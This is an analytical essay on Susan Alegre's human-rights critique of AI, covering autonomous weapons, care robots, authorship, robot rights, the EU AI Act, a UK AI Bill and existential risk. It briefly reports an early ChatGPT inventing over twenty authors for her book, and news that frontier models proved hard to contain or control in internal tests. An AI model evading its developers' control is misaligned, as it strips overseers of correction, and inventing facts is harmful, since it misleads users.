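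Alegre also asks who would be accountable for mass deaths caused by a glitch. She partly answers this in *Siri, Tell Us About Human Rights and Robot Wrongs*, from CIGI's Policy Prompt podcast, where she points out that if her dog injured someone in the park, she, not the dog, would end up in court. By the same principle, a state that launches a weapon it can't control should answer for what the weapon does. The principle works well for compensation but less well for war crimes, which generally require intent, because a commander who sincerely expected the weapon to work properly may have had none. This gap matters a good deal to Alegre's argument because she thinks the threat of criminal liability focuses people's attention better than fines do.

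The book proposes banning killer robots, according to a review in The Freethinker. In interviews Alegre has been more tentative, calling it "a big question" whether the world should allow fully autonomous weapons.

Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties decide by consensus and last agreed a new protocol in 2003. On 29 October 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The chair of the CCW committee, Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, proposed that states complete a draft protocol within two years.

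The convention's 128 parties met in Geneva in November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had warned that failure would leave civilians dangerously exposed. Halfway through the week, close to 100 countries supported a binding instrument by the campaign's own count, published in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The meeting ended in the early hours of 21 November with a mandate to begin drafting an instrument to regulate the weapons. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the meeting, welcomed the mandate. But Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) records that the parties did not agree to negotiate a binding ban, which the United States and others opposed. The instrument could still turn out to be the voluntary guidelines that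 the United States and Russia prefer.

Alegre had largely expected this. In 2024 she told Policy Prompt that it is hard to create urgency about a ban when governments know that key players won't join. Willing states could write a treaty without them, as supporters of the landmine ban did in 1997. Such a treaty would not bind the United States or Russia, but it might make it awkward for their allies to buy these weapons.

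### Care

Alegre bases her argument about care on dignity and the right to private and family life. She adds that depriving people of human touch could in some cases amount to inhuman and degrading treatment. Her evidence comes mostly from Japan, which has spent heavily on robots for its ageing population. She says researchers found that the robots often ended up in a cupboard because staff had to look after them. The robots took away the rewarding part of the job instead of freeing staff to do it, and left them with the drudgery.

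Alegre doesn't name the research in these interviews, but her description closely matches the anthropologist James Wright's book *Robots Won't Save Japan*. Wright (2023) announced the book in *New book*, where he says he did ethnographic research at key sites of Japanese robot development. Asian Robotics Review quotes a passage, apparently his, about a growing number of other studies in which robots tended to create more work for caregivers.

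Alegre reports a real finding but makes it sound more settled than it is. Danely, in *Relatives and Robots*, calls the evidence on real-world use patchy and notes that anthropologists of Japan have tended to be open to the technology. Hundt (2024), in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, finds Wright's book compelling but discusses exceptional cases in which roboticists did pay attention to care workers and the people they look after.

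Alegre would rather technology helped carers lift people than simulated affection. Lifting is dangerous, back-breaking work, and she suggests exoskeletons for carers instead of "a robot with a smiley bear face". She is wary of Paro, a furry robotic seal popular in Japanese care homes, partly because its sensors and microphones collect data on patients, according to House of Ethics. She likes to recount asking a developer whether his emotionally responsive device for elderly people wasn't just a dog. When he objected that dogs poo, she asked why he didn't invent something to pick it up.

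A machine that lifts people can fail in the same way as one that smiles at them, so the distinction, though attractive, has limits. Wright described in MIT Technology Review how staff at a care home gave up on a lifting robot within days because wheeling it from room to room took time away from residents. Whether anyone consulted the staff before buying a machine may matter more than what the machine is for.

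Paul Samson, CIGI's president, raised a tougher problem at the end of the Policy Prompt episode. He said an ageing country may have nobody available to do the work. Alegre's answer is to pay carers properly and make the job less punishing. That would help, but it can't supply workers the country doesn't have. If the alternative to a robot is no carer at all, it is hard to see how the robot violates anyone's dignity. Her objection applies fully when a care home that could employ people buys robots to avoid paying them.

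### Writers and artists

Early in 2023 Alegre asked ChatGPT who she was, and it described her as a private individual. She then asked who wrote her book *Freedom to Think*. It suggested an Australian biologist, apologised when she questioned this, and then gave more than 20 names, only one of them a woman's. She took this as evidence that the software was writing women out of their own work.

ChatGPT failed to name Alegre because her book came out in 2022, and at that time the system had been trained mostly on text written before the end of 2021. But it could have replied that it had no answer. Instead it made over 20 guesses, only one of them a woman, which suggests that it had learned to associate serious books with male authors.

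Article 27 of the UDHR gives everyone a right to take part in cultural life and gives authors a right to protection of their moral and material interests. AI companies trained models on copyrighted books without consent, credit or payment, which Alegre calls "intellectual asset-stripping". Most writers can't afford to sue, but Hollywood screenwriters won restrictions on the use of AI by going on strike together in 2023.

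In her chapter on creativity, Alegre turns, to her own surprise, from the strikes to the International Criminal Court, whose prosecutor has written that destroying cultural heritage can be a warning sign of genocide. She argues that heritage includes intangible things such as languages and folktales, and that relying on generative AI in place of artists could stop it growing, since the software is "just recycling stuff that's gone before". The comparison with the court's work is strained, because people who burn a library mean to destroy it, while a company selling a text generator is competing with authors, perhaps unfairly.

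"Recycling" is now a wrong description of what AI can do, because AI has helped produce proofs and proteins that nobody had made before. In November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis, unproved since 1859, was proved with AI. On 2 December Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about the statistics of objects called class groups. A team of AI agents did the work under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). General-purpose models have also designed new proteins, as OpenAI described in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026). About 11 per cent of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

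Novels may be different. A computer can check a proof and a laboratory can test a protein, so an AI system can find out when it has succeeded. No comparable test exists for a story, and software trained to please most readers could well produce endless competent imitations. The mathematics doesn't rule that out, but it does mean Alegre can't infer cultural stagnation just from how the technology works.

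The proofs don't affect Alegre's other argument, that creativity "is the work" and that someone who orders a novel from a machine hasn't done any, however good the novel. She also worries about lost skill, and cites research in which students' results rose while they used generative AI, then fell below their original level when they lost access to it. But she says she has written stories and poems since she was tiny, whether or not anyone would publish them or pay for them. People like her will presumably carry on, so the greater danger to culture is that they may be unable to earn a living from it, which is a matter of the economic rights that the screenwriters were defending.

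The Freethinker's reviewer finds the book biased against technology and, more broadly, thinks Alegre has a diminished view of human agency. The reviewer also objects that AI can help artists make prototypes and develop new ideas. Some authors do work this way. The Writing Platform's *AI* (2025) describes writers who use AI for creative prompts, research and administration, and calls it an exciting partner for some of them. Alegre herself dictated parts of *Human Rights, Robot Wrongs* to software when she had a frozen shoulder, and was impressed, but the software only transcribed passages she had already written by hand.

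Publishers have found the line harder to draw. Kill Your Darlings' *Writing in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* lists recent controversies, including Hachette's withdrawal of the novel *Shy Girl* and doubts about the originality of a regional winner of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize. These disputes suggest that many readers still care whether a person wrote what they are reading, which is mildly encouraging for Alegre. Xanthaki, the UN's special rapporteur on cultural rights, also addresses the subject in *Artificial intelligence and creativity*.

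### Hidden workers and the Luddites

Alegre also worries about people whose jobs exist because of AI. Poorly paid workers in Kenya, Uganda and India sorted through descriptions of child abuse, torture and suicide so that ChatGPT could learn to recognise such material. Alegre calls this the "exporting of trauma". Meta has paid $52 million to settle a claim by content moderators in the United States, which suggests that existing law can address this kind of harm, depending on where the workers live.

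Alegre expected critics to call her a Luddite, and she defends the original Luddites. On her account, the English workers who smashed cloth-making machines opposed employers who used the machines to cut wages and sell shoddy goods, rather than innovation itself. They lost "not because they were wrong, but because they were crushed". Hollywood's screenwriters also objected to the terms on which employers would use AI, but they had a union and a lawful right to strike. A Kenyan moderator working for a contractor is in a much weaker position.

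The Freethinker's review calls Alegre's position "neo-Luddism" and criticises it partly for not being radical enough. The reviewer blames a society organised around corporate profit and thinks the same technology could free people under other arrangements. Alegre's aims are more modest. She asks employers what a task is for before they automate it. Her favourite example of a bad idea came from a chief executive who looked forward to sending AI avatars to meetings with other people's avatars, and she wondered why they didn't just cancel the meetings.

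### Sophia and robot rights

In 2017 Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot with a woman's face. The UN Development Programme later made it an innovation champion for Asia and the Pacific. Alegre regards the citizenship as a regressive publicity stunt, since it honoured "a simulacrum of a woman" in a country that restricted the rights of real women. She sees the same habit in a technology conference that advertised AI-generated female speakers and collapsed when this came out.

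Her wider objection is that robot rights let makers disown their machines. She told Pondering AI that giving a machine rights treats it as autonomous, which is a way of "saying it's not our problem anymore". In her view, even a sentient machine would not be entitled to human rights, because animals are sentient and have only protection from cruelty. On responsibility, she cites a case against Romania at the European Court of Human Rights, brought after a pack of stray dogs in Bucharest attacked a woman and left her with life-changing injuries. The dogs had no owner, but the court held the state responsible because it had known of the danger and failed to deal with it. Alegre thinks governments are now in the same position with AI.

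Legal personhood is broader than this debate sometimes assumes, and an entity can have it without having feelings. Novara Media's *Do Androids Dream of Human Rights?* (2026), an interview with the scholar Lisa Siraganian, notes that companies have rights to religious freedom and that New Zealand has granted personhood to rivers. The example of companies supports Alegre's suspicion, since company law often shields the people behind a company from its debts, and a robot with its own legal personality could shield its manufacturer in the same way.

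But someone can take the moral status of machines seriously without wanting such a shield. The philosopher David Gunkel, in *Robot Rights* (2018), separates the question of whether robots can have rights from whether they should, and argues that how people relate to a machine may matter more than what goes on inside it. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them. The company says it is highly uncertain whether the models have moral status, according to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). The ban restricts what users may do and moves no liability from Anthropic to Claude. Alegre's own comparison with her dog allows for this, because the law protects the dog from cruelty but still sends her to court if it bites someone. She has good reason to oppose legal personhood that would shift blame onto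 machines, but that is no reason to dismiss the question of whether a machine could suffer.

Pope Leo XIV came close to Alegre's position on 30 October 2026. He told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, and that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. He also said that many of the ethical principles are already known and that the world needs institutions, especially international ones, to apply them (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, 2026). Alegre agrees about the principles but thinks most of the institutions already exist and need money and powers.

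## Existing law, new AI rules and existential risk

Alegre thinks that calls for global AI regulation mislead people by suggesting that no law yet applies to AI. In her book, she writes that privacy, anti-discrimination, labour, environmental, intellectual-property and criminal law already do, and that human-rights law underpins them all. According to the New Statesman, she would rather governments enforce these laws and fill "specific gaps" than create "grandiose new global regulators".

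Italy has shown that existing law can work quickly. In February 2023 its data-protection authority ordered the company behind Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. It relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a 2016 EU law that was not written with chatbot companions in mind. Amnesty International argues in *Unlawful by design* (2026) that generative AI systems built on unlawful web scraping conflict with human-rights law from the design stage onwards. If Amnesty is right, the industry has been breaking existing law for years while governments debated whether any rules applied.

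Alegre objects to waiting for a comprehensive AI law before using existing laws, but she does not oppose legislation itself. Her article *Recasting human rights for the digital age*, in the barristers' magazine Counsel, appeared under a line about the "urgent need for serious laws" to protect freedom of thought.

### A claim under the Human Rights Act

Britain's Human Rights Act 1998 lets people enforce most of the European Convention on Human Rights in domestic courts. Alegre told Pondering AI that public bodies such as schools and immigration departments must comply with the Act when they use AI.

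Suppose a council uses software to select benefit claimants for fraud checks, and one claimant suspects that it selected her because of her ethnicity. She would apply for judicial review, normally within three months, as someone directly affected by the decision. Her lawyers would probably argue discrimination and breach of her right to private life. They could add freedom of thought if the software had tried to infer her opinions, but judges know the privacy cases far better. The council would have to show that it had acted under clear legal rules and that any interference with her rights was proportionate. If it failed, the court could quash the decision and might award damages. If an Act of Parliament had required the decision, the court would try to interpret the Act compatibly with her rights. If that was impossible, it could only declare the Act incompatible and leave Parliament to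 respond.

Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man supported by the campaign group Liberty, won a case of this kind against South Wales Police in 2020. The Court of Appeal held that the force's rules on live facial recognition left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and that the force had not done enough to check the software for racial and sex bias. The court declared that the police had acted unlawfully. The force later resumed using the technology.

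A human-rights claim against a private company is harder to bring, because the Act binds only public authorities and bodies performing public functions. A chatbot user could sue under ordinary law, such as data protection or negligence, and ask the court to interpret it in the light of human rights. Or she could argue that the state had breached its positive obligations by failing to protect her from the company. Alegre's model for the argument against the state is the Romanian stray-dogs case, which was decided on the basis of physical integrity as part of private life.

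She also told Pondering AI that judicial review could potentially include "requiring the state to enact laws that will protect us". The Human Rights Act is poorly suited to that, because section 6 doesn't let claimants challenge a failure to introduce or pass legislation. A claimant could challenge a regulator that failed to use its powers, but a complaint that Parliament had never passed the necessary law would probably have to go to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. That court normally expects people to try their national courts first, so the process could take many years.

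Few people can afford to go to court. Alegre told The Evolving Leader that access to justice is a bigger problem than gaps in the law, since an individual has little realistic chance against a company with "extremely deep pockets". In England the loser also usually pays the winner's legal costs. Suing as a group doesn't always help. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court refused to let Richard Lloyd sue Google on behalf of about four million iPhone users without proving what each had suffered.

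Regulators with enough money can act where individuals can't afford to. Britain has at least 13 regulators with responsibilities touching on AI. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) describes a parliamentary hearing at which regulators warned that new powers would not be enough without more funding and closer cooperation. Alegre's diagnosis is very similar.

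Alegre told Pondering AI that individual lawsuits "call the alarm", showing how current law works in practice and making legislators face particular dangers, but she doesn't expect them to solve the problem. The chatbot cases support her view fairly well. Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI over her son's death, also campaigned for California's law on companion chatbots, which passed before her case settled. But this method depends on someone knowing they have been harmed, and a job applicant whom software has filtered out may never learn that software was involved.

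### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2026) calls it the first comprehensive AI regulation worldwide and traces its structure to European product-safety rules. The Act sorts AI systems into tiers of risk and applies a mixture of bans, risk regulation and self-regulation. Alegre did not discuss it in her interviews with Pondering AI and Policy Prompt, but two of its bans cover subjects she has worked on for years.

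The ban on manipulation covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It is enough for the system to have this objective, so a company can break the rule even if the attempt fails, as Alegre would want. However, the technique must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, whereas on her theory manipulation violates an absolute right whether or not further harm follows. A regulator might also struggle to show that the jealous lines of a chatbot like Eliza were a purposeful technique.

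The ban on emotion recognition applies only in workplaces and education, and it has exceptions for medical and safety uses. It does not cover a shop that infers customers' emotions from their faces, although other rules may apply.

Many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include software used in hiring, policing and the courts, were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In the meantime, a European rejected by a recruiter's software must rely on data-protection and equality law, which Alegre would have recommended even without the delay.

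The same amendment banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) that the ban had taken effect in December. Alegre had recommended something close to this, telling Pondering AI that where existing criminal law on sexual deepfakes is unclear or has gaps, legislators can "just create a criminal offense". Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is closer to her recommendation than the EU ban, because it makes it a crime to create such an image of an adult without consent. Still, European legislators used the same amendment to delay their broad rules and add a narrow one, which is decent evidence for her view that short, specific laws are easier to pass.

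Some legal scholars share her preference for rights over risk categories. *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* argues that the AI Act protects human rights less effectively because it departs from the GDPR's rights-based approach. Under the GDPR, people have rights over their data however risky the system is, while most of the AI Act's duties depend on a system's risk category. *The European Union's AI Act* adds that the Act leaves critical regulatory tasks largely to AI providers, without adequate oversight or effective redress.

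### The case for a British AI Bill

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, the most direct challenge to Alegre's programme from people who share her concern for human rights. The report accepts that many laws may already apply to AI but calls the legal landscape "patchy and confused". It asks for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator.

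The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that UK law mostly applies when someone uses an AI system, so responsibility falls on the user rather than the designer. Large developers can also pass liability on to smaller organisations that are less able to spot the risks. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) explains that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones, and that developers deal with the government's AI Security Institute only voluntarily. More money for enforcement would not fix this, because regulators would still lack the powers they need.

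The committee wants bans on uses incompatible with human rights, prior approval for other high-risk systems, and due diligence duties for everyone from the designer to the user. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including a ban on emotion inference. Alegre could fairly say that some of these proposals fill "specific gaps", and a British regulator is not a grandiose global one. But the committee found that the gaps extend from design to redress, which makes it harder to argue that enforcement should come before legislation.

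Official records of Alegre's evidence concern other subjects. In December 2021 she spoke about disinformation at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Her speaking notes, *A Holistic View of Freedom of Opinion and Expression* (Alegre, 2021), deal with Article 19 of the ICCPR rather than Article 18 and do not mention AI. In them, she distinguishes the absolute freedom to form and change opinions in the forum internum from the qualified freedom to express them. The Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Future of the UK Overseas Territories* (2018) lists her as a witness in her role as director of the Island Rights Initiative. She also made a submission for Shaheed's UN report on freedom of thought.

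### Existential risk

In her book, Alegre writes that the problem was the "thoughtless adoption of AI over art and humanity", not the future apocalypse described by "the so-called Godfathers of AI and their doom-monger friends". When Policy Prompt's host asked why such dark scenarios still haunt people, Alegre blamed hype, which makes AI look magical and inevitable, and "a bit of a sleight of hand". She said it suits companies to put AI into everything without anyone examining what that means.

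She was blunter on Pondering AI, where she said the argument that the world needs an international body and convention to manage AI's risks "absolutely is obfuscation", because it implies that no law exists now and encourages governments to do nothing "until we've done everything". She particularly disliked the idea that people who build and sell AI should run such a body.

These remarks concern priorities and motives. Alegre does not say in either interview whether AI could cause human extinction. She comes closest on The Evolving Leader, where she mentions military thought experiments in which an autonomous weapon stops responding and turns on the people who launched it. She thought this sounded like science fiction but might be "just around the corner", so she takes loss of control seriously in at least one setting. By calling people doom-mongers, she hints that the larger danger is imaginary,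 but she gives no argument for that.

Events since then have made it harder to dismiss the danger as distant. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, the work of making a model's aims match what people intend. The employees' warnings concern systems that already exist, though neither source shows that extinction is likely.

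Alegre's claim that talk of catastrophe diverts attention needs separate evidence, because it depends on what people do after hearing the warnings, not on whether the risk is real. Philosophers call this the distraction argument, and Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues examine it as one of three common objections in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025).

The claim that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms looks wrong when applied to the general public. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments in which 10,800 participants saw headlines about AI catastrophe, AI's immediate harms or its benefits. They found that the catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout, participants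 were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

Alegre has a better case when it comes to governments, because they have less room on their agendas. In October 2025 a witness told the Joint Committee that ministers had described their planned AI Bill as covering "tomorrow's models, not today's", according to the UK Parliament transcript. The witness expected the bill to be too narrow to cover systems such as ChatGPT. *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) found that a catastrophe-focused agenda was gaining influence in the European Commission's AI Office, competing with a tradition centred on human rights. Many officials in the office's safety unit had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and often gives great weight to humanity's long-term future.

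But the two concerns don't have to compete. The Joint Committee's chair at the time, David Alton, opened a hearing in its AI inquiry by quoting Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton on existential threats (Alton, 2025, *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The committee went on to write about deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and facial recognition. In that case, the warnings helped introduce an inquiry into the harms that Alegre wants governments to address.

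Alegre's suspicion that talk of existential risk serves companies also has some support. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* objected that a draft EU code of practice for the most capable models would make assessing many human-rights risks optional, and blamed corporate pressure. The final code requires companies to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The omission of discrimination is a loss, but the code does cover manipulation, the subject of Alegre's first book, alongside the risks that concern people who warn of AI catastrophe.

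Anthropic's pause is ambiguous evidence about its motives. A company that only wanted to make its product sound powerful could have issued the warning and carried on training. But the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, so it may have been a way to look responsible while giving up little. A warning may still be true even if it benefits the company that gives it.

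### Whether the world needs an international body

Alegre's objection to an AI authority run by AI companies is sound, but it doesn't apply to one run by governments. In 2022 she suggested a UN special envoy and a new convention for the forum internum, so she can't think that every new international institution is a distraction.

An AI convention already existed when Alegre dismissed the idea on Pondering AI. The Council of Europe, the human-rights organisation to which the Strasbourg court belongs, had opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024, and Britain, the United States and the EU signed it that month. It requires states to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights they have already accepted, to assess risks and to provide remedies. These requirements largely match what she argues for. But the convention also has the weakness she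 predicted, since it creates no court, exempts national security and lets each state choose how to deal with private companies. Even so, it has not stopped anyone from using existing law. In the UK Parliament transcript of a Joint Committee hearing on liability, members ask how Britain could put the convention's principles into practice.

Alegre's programme is weakest on catastrophic risk. She told Policy Prompt that it is worth protecting people within one country's borders whatever other countries do. This is true of nudification apps and biased hiring software, but a British regulator can do little about a dangerous model that a company trains and runs abroad. Lawsuits and fines usually follow harm, and they deter companies because someone survives to bring the case, so they are no help against extinction.

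Alegre often complains that "AI" lumps together technologies as different as gold and radioactive substances. The comparison is good, but it weakens her argument here. Most chemicals need no global authority of their own, yet governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 because nuclear material was unusually dangerous and one country's safeguards could not protect everyone else. If the most capable AI systems are similarly dangerous, her approach of treating each technology separately would support a specialised international body for them.

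### Whether she treats people as helpless

The Freethinker's reviewer complains instead that the book has a "very diminished notion of human agency", in which bodies such as the European Court of Human Rights impose regulation from above to protect helpless humans from machines. He also accuses Alegre of determinism, because he thinks society decides how technology develops.

The charge of determinism seems mistaken. Alegre often attacks the idea that AI is inevitable, which she told Policy Prompt was "designed almost to make us just sit down and let it roll over us". On The Evolving Leader she said that people choose through democracy how their society develops and can refuse technology meant to replace them. She advised businesses and individuals to ask what a product is for, let someone else buy it first and watch what happens. Human-rights courts also depend more on ordinary people than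 the reviewer implies. The Strasbourg court can rule against a government only if somebody, such as a woman attacked by stray dogs, brings it a case.

He has a better point about her proposed ban on selling chatbot companions, which would override the choices of adults who know they are talking to software. In her 2021 OSCE notes, Alegre stresses "agency in choosing the information we receive". An adult who chooses to confide in a chatbot exercises very similar agency, and she would have to explain why the law should protect one choice and forbid the other.
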